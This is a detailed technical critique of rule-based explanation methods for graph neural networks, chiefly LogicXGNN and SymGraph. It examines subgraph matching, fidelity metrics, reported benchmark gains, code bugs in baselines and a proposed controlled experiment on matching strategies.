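A footnote in the LogicXGNN paper states that hashing without features gives the structural patterns "an expressiveness equivalent to that of standard GNNs". The ring and triangles are a counterexample, and propane is one in the opposite direction. For a two-layer network, propane's end and middle carbons have the same hash, although their trees differ and a network that sums neighbours' vectors can separate them.

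SymGraph, a classifier that replaces the neural network with rules, also applies a WL hash to each node's neighbourhood. In February 2026, Geng and colleagues claimed in Proposition 3.3 that its predicates can separate subgraphs that standard networks cannot, and their proof uses the same ring and triangles. This extra power is useful in a classifier, which only has to predict the right label, but in an explanation it allows distinctions that the network never makes.

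The proposition's proof assumes that different subgraphs have different hashes. This holds for the ring and triangles, but not for the two hubs described earlier.

The proof also has a gap where it considers two neighbourhoods with the same topology in which two neighbours in different positions have swapped features. The second carbon in methoxyethane (C–C–O–C) and the carbon next to the oxygen in propanol (C–C–C–O) have such neighbourhoods. Each has one carbon neighbour and one oxygen neighbour, so a standard network gives them equal vectors after one round. The vectors can differ after the second round, although the proof concludes that they remain equal after every later round. The oxygen has two neighbours in methoxyethane and one in propanol. If the first layer has an entry that is positive only for an oxygen with two neighbours, the second layer can separate the carbons.

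### What each kind of match guarantees

The next table shows which kinds of equivalence follow from a match in a standard network without degree scaling. Isomorphism here means that two nodes' whole receptive fields are identical, including features. Matching only a small pattern, such as a nitro group, guarantees less because atoms outside the pattern can change the embedding.

| Match | Architectural | Embedding | State | Output | Real-world |
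|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | yes | yes | yes | yes | usually |
| WL hash without features | no | no | no | no | no |
| Computation tree with features | yes | yes | yes | for the node only | no |
| Embedding distance below a cutoff | no | approximately | no | no | no |
| LogicXGNN's condition 2 | no | no | approximately | no | no |

Condition 2 comes closest to state equivalence because its grounding rules approximate the embedding bits, though only within one topology. Neither the bits nor the grounding rules guarantee that one matched subgraph could replace another without changing the prediction, although calling them "functionally equivalent" suggests this.

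Each method can also miss equivalent subgraphs. An isomorphism test rejects the two hubs, although no standard network can separate them. Comparing trees misses the carbons in ethanol and 2,2-dimethoxypropane, which an averaging network treats alike. A small distance cutoff can separate nitromethane from nitrosomethane despite their equal scores. Condition 2 rejects the oxygens in ethylene oxide and 1,4-dioxane because their hashes differ, even though their embeddings are equal for every choice of weights.

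### Joining different topologies with OR

A LogicXGNN predicate covers only one topology, but the final rule can join several predicates with OR. The nitrogens in nitromethane, nitroethane and nitrobenzene have different two-step hashes. 2-Methyl-2-nitropropane, in which the carbon next to the nitrogen has three other neighbours, adds a fourth. A rule that covers all four molecules needs at least four predicates, and each topology must have occurred in training.

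The rules for BAMultiShapes show that different predicates can stand for the same shape. Geng and colleagues interpret the clause (p52 AND p55) as "house and wheel" and (p280 AND p113) as "wheel and grid". The clauses share no predicates, so at least two predicates represent the wheel. These interpretations come from the researchers, who knew the correct shapes.

OR can also join patterns that the network handles in different ways, as long as both lead to the same class. Being joined by OR is therefore an even weaker relation than output equivalence, which requires the prediction to stay the same when one pattern replaces the other in a given graph.

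In their SymGraph paper, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an exact structural match for node classification "may limit generalization" when the data contain noise or small structural changes. Their alternative describes each neighbourhood by the average features of its orbits but still indexes the description by the neighbourhood's hash, so a topology that never occurred in training has no index.

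Containment can cover such topologies, since the condition "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours" is true in all four nitro compounds, whatever else is attached to the carbon. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that if adding nodes, edges or features can never change a node classifier's answer from yes to no, a finite OR of tree-shaped conditions like this one describes the classifier exactly. The result is less useful for networks that average, because an extra neighbour can lower an average and reverse the answer.

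### Does embedding distance track function?

If exact topology is too strict, closeness in embedding space might identify subgraphs with the same function. Negishi, Gärtner and Welke (2025) tested a related idea for whole graphs in *WILTing Trees*, comparing 48 GNNs before and after training on each of three datasets: Mutagenicity, ENZYMES (proteins sorted by enzyme class) and Lipophilicity (how readily molecules dissolve in fat).

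They defined the functional distance between two graphs by their true labels. In classification, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. In regression, it is the difference between the two values, divided by the full range. For each graph $G$, they then compared its $k$ nearest neighbours in embedding space with all the other graphs:

$$\text{ALI}_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{D}} \big(B_k(G) - A_k(G)\big)$$

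$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $A_k(G)$ is the average functional distance from $G$ to its $k$ nearest graphs, and $B_k(G)$ is the average distance to the rest. If one of a molecule's five nearest neighbours and half of the remaining molecules have a different label from it, the molecule contributes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A positive total means that nearby graphs tend to have similar labels.

Training consistently raised this score, and the scores of trained and untrained networks overlapped little. Networks with higher scores also tended to perform better. The table gives the rank correlations between score and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, for four values of $k$ from 1 to 20. The correlations are negative for Lipophilicity because performance there is measured by error.

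| Dataset | Performance measure | Training graphs | Test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | accuracy | 0.61 to 0.66 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| ENZYMES | accuracy | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Lipophilicity | error | −0.65 to −0.60 | −0.57 to −0.55 |

Negishi and colleagues also compared embedding distances with structural distances, which ignore the labels. Training did not consistently bring the two closer together, and their agreement did not correlate with performance. This suggests that a trained network's embeddings reflect the task more than overall structural similarity.

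The result is weaker evidence for learned matching of subgraphs. A network that separates the classes well will usually have high accuracy and neighbours with matching labels, so the two should correlate somewhat. The functional distance also uses true labels instead of the network's predictions, and compares whole graphs, not subgraphs. Two molecules can share a label because of unrelated groups, so the experiment doesn't show that nearby subgraphs can replace each other.

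### Which subgraphs determine the distance

Negishi and colleagues then looked for the subgraphs behind the distances. They arranged all WL labels in a tree, with each label below the one it came from in the previous round, and gave every label $c$ a weight $w_c$. The distance between graphs $G$ and $H$ is

$$d(G,H) = \sum_c w_c\,|\nu_c(G) - \nu_c(H)|$$

where $\nu_c(G)$ counts how often label $c$ occurs in $G$. Suppose only two labels have non-zero weights: 0.2 for "nitrogen" and 0.5 for "nitrogen with one carbon and two oxygens". Nitromethane has one of each and acetic acid has neither, so the distance is 0.7. All the other differences between the molecules count for nothing.

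They fitted the weights so that these distances matched the embedding distances of three-layer GCNs. For networks with mean pooling, they used each label's share of the nodes instead of its count. Across the three datasets and two kinds of pooling, the typical error was between 0.008 and 0.031 on distances scaled from 0 to 1, compared with 0.060 to 0.122 when every label had the same weight. For a GCN with sum pooling on Mutagenicity, setting about 95% of the weights to zero still gave a much better fit than equal weights. Some of the labels with zero weight may have been too rare to affect the fit, so a zero weight doesn't prove that the network ignores a subgraph.

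Among labels found in at least 1% of the Mutagenicity graphs, two of the four with the largest weights corresponded to known toxic groups. One was an epoxide, a three-membered ring with an oxygen, and the other was an aliphatic halide, in which a halogen such as chlorine is attached to a non-aromatic carbon. But the WL label alone doesn't guarantee a three-membered ring, because the oxygen in ethylene oxide, the simplest epoxide, has the same label as the oxygens in 1,4-dioxane, which is a six-membered ring.

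The weights could also help find equivalent subgraphs with different topologies. The distance between two labels is the sum of the weights along the path between them in the tree. If every weight on that path is zero, replacing nodes that have one label with nodes that have the other doesn't change the fitted distance, as long as all other labels stay the same. Negishi and colleagues used the weights to find influential subgraphs, so using them to find equivalent ones would need its own test on the network.

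### Equivalent in chemistry, different for the network

Chemists can group structures by their effects even when their topologies differ greatly. The SymGraph paper by Geng and colleagues lists three-membered rings containing an atom other than carbon, aromatic nitro groups and aromatic nitroso groups as documented mutagenic motifs. All three take part in reactions that can damage DNA, so they have a similar role in predicting mutagenicity, but swapping one for another may change how mutagenic a molecule is. Nitro and nitroso are the most similar of the three, yet the example network gives them different classes on naphthalene.

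The opposite case is an activity cliff, a pair of very similar molecules with very different biological effects. 1-Naphthylamine and 2-naphthylamine differ only in where an amine group is attached to naphthalene. 2-Naphthylamine is known to cause bladder cancer in humans, while the evidence that 1-naphthylamine causes cancer is much weaker. The two molecules have the same collection of one-layer computation trees, so every standard one-layer network gives them the same output. A second layer can separate them because it captures how close the amine is to the bond shared by the two rings.

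Adding layers would not let the network distinguish ethylene oxide from 1,4-dioxane. Ethylene oxide is a known mutagen, while 1,4-dioxane has mostly tested negative for mutagenicity. A LogicXGNN rule that classified only ethylene oxide as mutagenic would be more chemically accurate than the network's prediction, but it would explain the network incorrectly, because the network must give both molecules the same class.

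## What the claimed generalisation gains rest on

Geng and colleagues base their claim of better generalisation on LogicXGNN scoring higher than GraphTrail and GLGExplainer on all five standard datasets. But these are complete methods that also differ in how they find patterns, fit rules and display them, so matching may account for little of the lead.

### Data-grounded fidelity

Data-grounded fidelity evaluates a formula on the subgraphs shown to users instead of on the method's internal symbols, such as GraphTrail's trees or GLGExplainer's clusters. Geng and colleagues define it as

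$$\text{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(G) = y(G)]}{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}}$$

The sums run over the test graphs. $y(G)$ is the class the network predicts for graph $G$, $\hat{y}(G)$ is the class the rules predict, and $w_c$ is a weight for class $c$. The term $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the two classes agree and 0 if they don't. The rules predict a class only when exactly one class's rule is true. If none or more than one is true, the prediction counts as wrong.

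The weights can change the score a lot. Suppose the network puts 80 of 100 test graphs in class 1 and 20 in class 0, and the rules always predict class 1. If every graph counts the same, the score is 80%. If each class 0 graph counts four times as much, the two classes have the same total weight and the score falls to 50%. Geng and colleagues use weights so that small classes don't count too little, but don't give the values.

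### Scores on five datasets

For each dataset, Geng and colleagues trained a GCN on 80% of the graphs and tested the explanations on the other 20%. They repeated this with three random seeds, which also changed the network's training. In the table, "internal" is fidelity computed on a method's own symbols, and "grounded" is data-grounded fidelity. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, internal | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, internal | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
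|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.50 | 31.09 | 84.67 | 79.82 | 82.67 |
| BBBP | 52.50 | no rules | 97.17 | 50.00 | 85.32 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.16 | 38.98 | 73.90 | 65.93 | 81.36 |
| NCI1 | 58.09 | 9.61 | 68.70 | 60.04 | 73.81 |
| IMDB | 53.50 | 0.00 | 66.67 | 35.35 | 74.16 |

On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN leads GraphTrail by less than 3 points, and GraphTrail's score varied by 3.6 points between runs, so it is hard to tell which method is better on that dataset. On the other four datasets, LogicXGNN leads by 14 to 39 points.

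Averaged over the five datasets, LogicXGNN scores 79.5 and GraphTrail scores 58.2 when grounded. This difference is the gain of "over 20%" that the paper reports. But GraphTrail's internal average, before its trees are turned into subgraphs, is 78.2, so that conversion accounts for about 20 of the 21 points. Before the conversion, GraphTrail already matches exactly, by comparing whole trees, and it agrees with the network more often than LogicXGNN does on BAMultiShapes and BBBP.

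### Do the scores weight the classes alike?

This calculation compares two kinds of score that may treat the classes differently. Armgaan and colleagues define GraphTrail's fidelity as the unweighted share of graphs on which the formula and the network agree, whereas data-grounded fidelity is weighted. The difference matters most for BBBP, where only about a quarter of the molecules fail to cross the blood-brain barrier.

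GraphTrail's grounded score on BBBP was 50.00 in every run. None of the subgraphs it displayed for this dataset was chemically valid, so presumably none matched a molecule and the rules put every molecule in class 0. That is right for all of class 0 and wrong for all of class 1, which gives 50% if the score weights the two classes equally. Unweighted accuracy would be about 25%, assuming class 0 contains the molecules that don't cross the blood-brain barrier.

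LogicXGNN's score on the same dataset doesn't match an average that weights the two classes equally. In a separate table, Geng and colleagues report that its rules were right for 47.86% of class 0 and 98.16% of class 1. The simple average of these is 73.0%, but the reported fidelity is 85.32%, close to the overall share the rules got right, about 86%. Unless the two tables describe different rules, the paper seems to use different weightings for the two methods' BBBP scores.

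Leaving BBBP out is safer. On the other four datasets, GraphTrail averages 73.5 internally and 60.3 when grounded, and LogicXGNN averages 78.0. LogicXGNN therefore leads by 17.7 points. GraphTrail's drop during grounding accounts for 13.2 of them, or about three-quarters of the lead, compared with nearly all of it when BBBP is included. The other 4.5 points could reflect better predicates, better rule fitting or chance.

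How much GraphTrail lost may depend on how many of its subgraphs were valid, since a bug in its code produced impossible ones. On Mutagenicity, 62% were valid and the score fell by 8 points. On BBBP, none were and it fell by 47, although the different weights may account for part of that. (The introduction to the Geng and colleagues paper says that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity was valid, which conflicts with the 62% in its own results.)

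### GLGExplainer lost its learned matching

GLGExplainer assigns subgraphs to concepts by learned similarity. Geng and colleagues write that the baselines rely "solely on purely structural matching", which is true of how they evaluated GLGExplainer but not of the method itself. To compute data-grounded fidelity, they replaced its clusters with example subgraphs and used VF2 to search for exact copies. On the four datasets where GLGExplainer produced rules, its average fidelity fell from 57.8 to 19.9.

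Random guessing between two classes would score higher. Such low scores are possible because ambiguous predictions count as wrong. In one set of GLGExplainer's rules for Mutagenicity, a subgraph that stands for one class is contained in a larger subgraph that stands for the other, so a molecule with the larger subgraph can satisfy both rules. In GLGExplainer's own matching, each piece belongs to exactly one cluster, so the larger piece would not automatically count as the smaller one.

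The low scores are a good reason not to read GLGExplainer's subgraphs as literal conditions. But they don't show that structural matching generalises worse than learned matching, because GLGExplainer was designed for learned matching and fitted using it.

GLGExplainer also needs outside knowledge to define its concepts. Geng and colleagues supplied it with concepts that LogicXGNN had found, and they tuned the local explainer themselves because the published code did not include that step. They found the results sensitive to settings and random seeds.

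### What else differs between the methods

LogicXGNN's rules always give exactly one class, so it never loses points for ambiguity. GraphTrail avoids most of this penalty because it writes a rule for only one class, and Geng and colleagues assign any graph that doesn't satisfy the rule to the other class. By their own definition, a graph that satisfies no rule should count as wrong, so GraphTrail benefits from a default that the definition doesn't mention.

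GraphTrail and GLGExplainer are also limited to one example subgraph per concept, while LogicXGNN can use grounding rules that accept many combinations of features. The comparison would be more informative if each method used the same kind of description. GraphTrail's trees could be written as conditions, such as "a nitrogen with one carbon neighbour and two oxygen neighbours" for a one-layer network. These conditions would match exactly the same nodes as the trees, so grounded fidelity would equal internal fidelity. Alternatively, LogicXGNN could be restricted to one example per predicate.

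The methods also differ in how many patterns they can use. GraphTrail combines a limited set of trees, while LogicXGNN's final decision tree can use any predicate found in the training graphs, of which BAMultiShapes has thousands.

Geng and colleagues report LogicXGNN's best result across several depths of this tree, but they don't say whether they used the test graphs to choose the depth. If they did, the scores are somewhat too high. BAMultiShapes and IMDB have only 200 test graphs each, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, and picking the depth with the best test score partly selects for luck. They ran the baselines with default settings.

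Most importantly, the paper reports no ablation that compares condition 1 (an exact copy) with condition 2 (the same topology plus a grounding rule). The claim about functionally equivalent subgraphs is about condition 2, but every LogicXGNN score apparently uses condition 2, and there is no condition 1 score to compare it with.

IMDB offers an indirect check because its nodes have no features. Grounding rules relax only the features, so on IMDB there is nothing to relax unless the software adds something, such as each node's degree. The two conditions should then give almost the same matches. But LogicXGNN's largest lead over GraphTrail, 38.8 points, is on IMDB, so that lead probably has another cause. LogicXGNN's score in that comparison, 74.16 ± 6.75, is also identical to the figure the paper lists for the rules' accuracy on IMDB's true labels, so one of the two may be a copying error.

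### Other networks and larger datasets

Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more kinds of GNN: GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT. Each cell gives LogicXGNN's fidelity, followed by the higher of the two baselines' fidelities.

| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 82.67 / 72.02 | 100.00 / 73.69 | 83.00 / 72.81 | 100.00 / 82.98 |
| BBBP | 85.32 / 50.00 | 79.16 / 50.00 | 80.08 / 50.00 | 83.75 / 50.00 |
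| Mutagenicity | 81.36 / 65.93 | 79.23 / 61.69 | 77.96 / 61.80 | 77.27 / 61.80 |
| IMDB | 74.16 / 35.35 | 76.00 / 25.67 | 75.00 / 25.67 | 72.50 / 26.98 |
| NCI1 | 73.81 / 60.04 | 69.70 / 59.25 | 74.20 / 61.84 | 68.11 / 57.67 |

LogicXGNN leads in every cell, so its advantage doesn't depend on one type of network. But the same differences in grounding and scoring apply to every column. The baseline scores 72.02 for the GCN on BAMultiShapes here but 79.82 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why.

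The two perfect scores are as uninformative as GraphTrail's score of 1.00 on the same dataset, described earlier. The GraphSAGE and GAT networks being explained each classified only 95 of the 200 graphs correctly (47.5%), so they probably put every graph in the same class.

The way these networks combine neighbours would produce this behaviour if every node in BAMultiShapes starts with the same features. GraphSAGE usually averages the neighbours' vectors, and GAT takes a weighted average with weights that add up to one. Averaging identical vectors returns the same vector, however many neighbours a node has, so every node in every graph would have the same embedding and every graph would get the same class. GIN adds the neighbours' vectors and a standard GCN scales them by degree, so their embeddings can depend on how many neighbours a node has, and both networks reached 80.5% accuracy.

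A fidelity score therefore needs a baseline that always predicts the network's most common class. On BAMultiShapes, that baseline would presumably have matched LogicXGNN's 100% for GraphSAGE and GAT. It would also help in reading the results for three large collections of social networks:

| Dataset | Graphs | Largest graph (nodes) | What the network predicts | LogicXGNN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
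| Reddit | 203,088 | 197 | whether a thread is a discussion | 87.39 |
| Twitch | 127,094 | 452 | whether a user plays one game or several | 59.71 |
| GitHub | 12,725 | 957 | whether developers follow web or machine learning projects | 65.01 |

If the two classes have equal total weight, a rule that always predicts the same class scores 50, so the rules for Twitch add only about 10 points. The paper's log of individual runs gives an even lower Twitch average of 56.8. Neither baseline finished within 12 hours on any of these datasets, so the results show that LogicXGNN is faster but can't show that it matches patterns better.

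### When a test graph has a new topology

A node whose topology never occurred in training can't satisfy any LogicXGNN predicate, so a graph made up entirely of such nodes gets a default class, as in the IMDB rules described earlier. In the published rules, the default is "not mutagenic" for Mutagenicity and "crosses the blood-brain barrier" for BBBP. The Mutagenicity default is a particular problem for toxicity screening, because the rules would classify a molecule with an unfamiliar structure as safe even if the network had flagged it.

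This problem may not show up in the fidelity score. Suppose 100 test molecules contain only new topologies, and the network classifies 60 of them as not mutagenic. The rules give the same label to those 60, so all 60 count as successes, even though the rules recognised nothing in them.

Most new graphs probably contain a mixture of familiar and new neighbourhoods, and the new ones matter only if the rules would have needed them. The depth-3 rules for Mutagenicity refer to just seven predicates, so most atoms in a molecule have no effect on the result, even if their topology is new. If the seven patterns are common, the rules can have high fidelity on a random test set without handling new topologies. Geng and colleagues don't report how many test nodes had a new topology, or how fidelity differed between graphs with and without such nodes.

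### Exact topology without a neural network

SymGraph, the rule-based classifier discussed earlier, helps show how limiting exact topology is. Like LogicXGNN, it uses hashes and orbits, but it predicts the true labels directly, without learning from a network's embeddings.

For each topology, SymGraph trains a decision tree to predict the graph's label from the features of the neighbourhood. The leaf that a node reaches becomes its feature state, and a predicate is a topology paired with a state. For example, one leaf for a three-neighbour topology might contain nitrogens with two oxygen neighbours. SymGraph then counts the nodes in each graph that match each predicate and passes the counts to a final classifier, either one decision tree or a random forest (many trees combined by voting). An evolutionary search sets the number of leaves in each topology's tree, up to 16. It keeps the settings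 that work best, combines and slightly changes them, and penalises large numbers of leaves.

The table compares SymGraph's accuracy with that of GIN, averaged over five seeds. PROTEINS is a dataset of protein structures.

| Dataset | GIN | SymGraph, one tree | SymGraph, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 68.5 | 72.9 | 78.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 83.0 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| NCI1 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 84.7 |
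| BBBP | 87.7 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| IMDB | 69.5 | 74.5 | 78.6 |

The forest beats GIN on all five datasets, although the difference on Mutagenicity is small compared with the variation between seeds (1.1 points for the forest and 1.6 for GIN). The single tree, which is much easier to read, is less accurate than GIN on the three molecular datasets. Better training might improve GIN. Geng and colleagues gave it 32 hidden dimensions and used its accuracy on the training data to decide when to stop training, which doesn't protect against overfitting.

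In their ablations, they removed three parts of SymGraph in turn. The table gives the accuracy on Mutagenicity.

| Version | One tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| Features grouped by distance from the centre instead of by orbit | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| Presence of each predicate instead of its count | 80.1 | 83.4 |
| No evolutionary search | 79.8 | 82.8 |

Replacing counts with presence had a larger effect on PROTEINS, where the single tree fell from 72.9 to 66.7. LogicXGNN records only presence, which may also lower its fidelity. None of the ablations relaxes the exact topology, so the experiment doesn't show whether a looser structural match would do better.

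The results show that predicates based on exact topology can achieve good accuracy on ordinary test splits, where training and test graphs come from the same collection, and can generalise to new graphs without a GNN's learned representations. The size of the neighbourhoods is probably important. SymGraph uses neighbourhoods that extend only one or two steps from each node, and Geng and colleagues explain that larger ones would produce patterns unique to particular graphs.

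SymGraph could be highly accurate and still explain GIN poorly. On Mutagenicity, the forest is wrong on 15.2% of molecules and GIN on 17.0%. With these error rates, the forest's fidelity to GIN could be anywhere from 67.8% to 98.2%. It is lowest if the two never misclassify the same molecule, because they then disagree on 32.2% of molecules, and highest if GIN also misclassifies every molecule that the forest does.

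### Explanations and shifted data

Ordinary splits are an easy test of generalisation because the test graphs resemble the training graphs. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used harder splits. They divided molecules into four groups by a property such as weight, trained on one group and tested on the other three. They did the same with synthetic graphs, grouped by properties such as the number of planted shapes.

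Their study evaluates local explainers, which mark important nodes, instead of rules. For each explainer, they trained a new network with a penalty for relying on nodes outside the explanation. They then compared its accuracy on the shifted test data, $P_E$, with that of an ordinary network, $P_0$:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{P_E - P_0}{P_0} \times 100\%$$

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain in accuracy, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.77 gives a score of 10%. The idea is that an explanation that identifies the true causes of a label should help a network on unfamiliar data.

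Explanations based on expert annotations or known planted shapes usually improved accuracy. With GAT networks trained on the lightest quarter of a mutagenicity dataset, the score was 10.35%. Most of the eight automatic explainers also had positive scores when the molecules were grouped by weight, but the gains were smaller.

On a synthetic dataset with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, mainly because of structural matching. Zhang and colleagues reduced each explainer's output to one representative subgraph and marked every exact copy of it as important. This subgraph was often three nodes in a row, a pattern that occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Every node was then marked as important, so the penalty had no effect and the new network was trained like an ordinary one. A zero score in this case reflects the choice of representative subgraph more than the explainer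 itself.

The published scores are also biased upward, because for each training group Zhang and colleagues report the largest of the scores from the other three groups. If an explanation had no real effect and the three scores were independent and equally likely to be above or below zero, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight.

EGS also measures something different from fidelity. If a network relies on a misleading feature, a faithful explanation will identify that feature, and training another network to rely on it should lower the EGS score. The useful part of EGS for rule-based explanations is how it splits the data. One could build rules from light molecules, then measure how often they match the network's predictions on heavy ones.

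### An experiment that changes only the matcher

The closest published comparison is the GraphTrail paper's test of GLGExplainer with learned and with exact matching. Besides the drops on Mutagenicity and BAMultiShapes described earlier, exact matching lowered fidelity from 0.74 to 0.61 on MUTAG and from 0.57 to 0.49 on NCI1. But the test can't separate the effect of the matcher from the effect of poorly chosen examples.

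A controlled experiment would train one network, build LogicXGNN's predicates and final decision tree once, and keep all of them fixed. Only the test for whether a node matches a predicate would change. Four versions would cover the main possibilities:

- **Exact copy:** the node's whole neighbourhood has the same topology and features as a training neighbourhood with that predicate.
- **Grounding rule:** the topology is the same and the features satisfy the predicate's rule.
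- **Embedding bits:** the topology is the same and the network gives the node the same bits.
- **Nearest embedding:** this works like the previous test, except that a node with a new topology takes the predicate of the training node with the closest embedding.

The versions differ only on nodes that aren't exact copies of training examples:

| New node's neighbourhood | Exact copy | Grounding rule | Embedding bits | Nearest embedding |
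|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known topology, known features | match | usually a match | match | match |
| Known topology, new features | no match | possible | possible | possible |
| New topology | no match | no match | no match | match |

Using one decision tree for all four is reasonable because they mostly agree on the training graphs. Every training node is an exact copy of itself, and the grounding rules differ only where they fail to reproduce the network's bits. (Degree scaling in a GCN can cause occasional exceptions.)

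Comparing exact copies with grounding rules would test the claim about condition 2 directly. Condition 2 can gain much only in the second row of the table, so even a large improvement would show generalisation to new features, not to new topologies. Comparing grounding rules with embedding bits would show how much is lost in translating the network's groups into readable conditions. Only nearest embedding could show a benefit from learned matching across different topologies, and LogicXGNN doesn't do that kind of matching.

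A further version would test whether the network's representations matter. It would keep the topologies but group the features by the true labels, as SymGraph does, and fit a new decision tree to the network's predictions. If the tree's fidelity were just as high, the gain would come from having flexible feature conditions, whether or not they were derived from the network's representations.

Each test should use both random splits and scaffold splits. A scaffold split puts molecules with the same core ring structure in the same set, so the cores in the test set never occur in training. New topologies should then be more common in the test set, but small neighbourhoods can still recur in molecules with different cores. The researchers should therefore count the test nodes with new topologies and report fidelity separately for graphs in which none, some or all of the nodes have them. They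 should also choose the tree's depth on separate validation graphs, report agreement for each class and include a rule that always predicts the most common class as a baseline.

Even small differences between matchers could be informative, because all of them would be tested on the same graphs. Mutagenicity has about 867 test molecules in an 80/20 split. Suppose grounding rules agree with the network on 40 molecules where exact copies don't, and the reverse happens on 20. Grounding rules then lead by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9. Repeating the experiment with new splits and newly trained networks would show whether a lead of that size is consistent.

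## How to check that a match is faithful

Fidelity measures how often a rule's predictions agree with the network's. It can't show whether the subgraphs that count as a match affect the network in the same way, or whether the explanation displays the subgraph that the method matched. Published methods have sometimes displayed the wrong subgraph, which is easier to detect than a match between subgraphs with different effects.

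### Wrong atoms and unrepresentative examples

GraphTrail's code stores two copies of each computation tree, one with atom types and one with node IDs. To draw a subgraph, it pairs the copies by position, so the first atom type in one list goes to the first node in the other. Geng and colleagues found that the two lists can be in different orders, which puts atom types on the wrong nodes. A comment in the code already labels the assumption that the orders match "Incorrect".

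Formaldehyde, for example, has a carbon bonded to an oxygen and two hydrogens. Suppose one list gives the types in the order carbon, hydrogen, hydrogen, oxygen, while the other gives the nodes in the order hydrogen, carbon, hydrogen, oxygen. The drawing then has a hydrogen in the middle with three bonds, which is impossible.

Geng and colleagues report that GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the bug and said they had redrawn the subgraphs in their own paper by hand to avoid such errors. The developers also replied that the bug doesn't affect fidelity, because the formula uses trees, not drawings. That is true of the internal score, but users see only the drawings. The redrawing also makes the toxic groups in GraphTrail's published Mutagenicity formula weaker evidence of what the software finds by itself.

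GLGExplainer takes its subgraphs from real molecules, so they are chemically possible, but they may represent its clusters badly. Armgaan and colleagues sampled random members of the clusters. In one run on MUTAG, the five graphs sampled for class 0 were of four different types. In another run, three graphs closely resembled graphs from the opposite class. Users see the best-matching example, which does not show this variation.

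Armgaan and colleagues also found that the code behind the original Mutagenicity explanations left out training graphs without a nitro or amine group. When they included all the graphs, the explanations became more varied and performance fell. This filtering could be partly why Azzolin and colleagues reported a perfect purity score for this dataset.

Armgaan and colleagues emailed GLGExplainer's developers about these inconsistencies and got no response. Geng and colleagues did get a reply. The developers said they had also struggled to reproduce their results and blamed "high stochasticity" in training.

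### Validity, coverage and stability

Geng and colleagues use three measures to detect problems of this kind. Validity is the share of displayed subgraphs that are real chemical fragments found in the dataset. Coverage is the share of a class that the rules still classify correctly after all invalid subgraphs are removed. To measure stability, they compare the explanations from three runs and divide the number of subgraphs that appear in all three by the number in the run that produced the most. If each run produces six subgraphs and the same four appear every time, stability is 67%. All figures in the table are percentages. GLGExplainer found no rules for BBBP.

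| Measure | Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Mutagenicity | 100.0 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Validity | BBBP | no rules | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Coverage, class 0 | Mutagenicity | 6.1 | 0.0 | 80.1 |
| Coverage, class 1 | Mutagenicity | 75.0 | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| Coverage, class 0 | BBBP | no rules | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Coverage, class 1 | BBBP | no rules | 0.0 | 98.2 |
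| Stability | Mutagenicity | 40.0 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| Stability | BBBP | no rules | 20.0 | 60.0 |

LogicXGNN scores 100% on validity because it copies its subgraphs from training molecules. Random pieces of those molecules would score the same. A validity check can therefore catch a bug in how subgraphs are drawn, but it doesn't test whether a subgraph affects the network's predictions.

The coverage figures seem inconsistent in how they count default predictions. Geng and colleagues call GraphTrail's default to class 0 a shortcut, and its coverage of that class is zero. But LogicXGNN's rules for BBBP also have a default, which assigns class 1 to molecules that match none of their patterns. If the 98.2% coverage figure includes these molecules, part of it also comes from a default.

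Stability is hard to interpret here because each run also trained a new network. If two networks learned different patterns, a faithful explainer should explain them differently, and its stability should fall. Running the explainer several times on one network would avoid this. LogicXGNN is deterministic, so it would then score 100%. Its instability in the table therefore comes from the retrained networks or from how it responds to them.

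Geng and colleagues compared the methods with five or six concepts per class, after finding that LogicXGNN was almost perfectly stable with three. With so few concepts, one subgraph can change a score by 10 points or more.

### Agreement on familiar data

None of these measures involves changing a graph and running the network on it again, so a rule can do well on all of them and still match the wrong substructure. If the test set for the learned-matching rule from the first section contained only nitrobenzene and benzoic acid, the rule would have a fidelity of 100%. Its mistake of accepting an amine group as a nitro group would appear only when someone tested it on aniline.

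In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found this effect in Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained small Transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences such as `([]{})`. To make a prediction, a Transformer compares a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions, and the result determines which earlier brackets affect the prediction.

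The researchers then simplified those vectors in two ways. They either replaced each vector with the centre of its k-means cluster or kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most. They calculated both simplifications from 1,000 training sequences and ran the rest of the network unchanged.

With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from the training data. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Clustering led to a similar gap. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

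A third simplification made the opposite error. It let each position use only the earlier position with the highest score. It matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

Friedman and colleagues also found the gap in larger Transformers that predicted the next character of code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested code and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Their results suggest that the gap is larger when a prediction depends on using one feature precisely than when many local clues support the same prediction.

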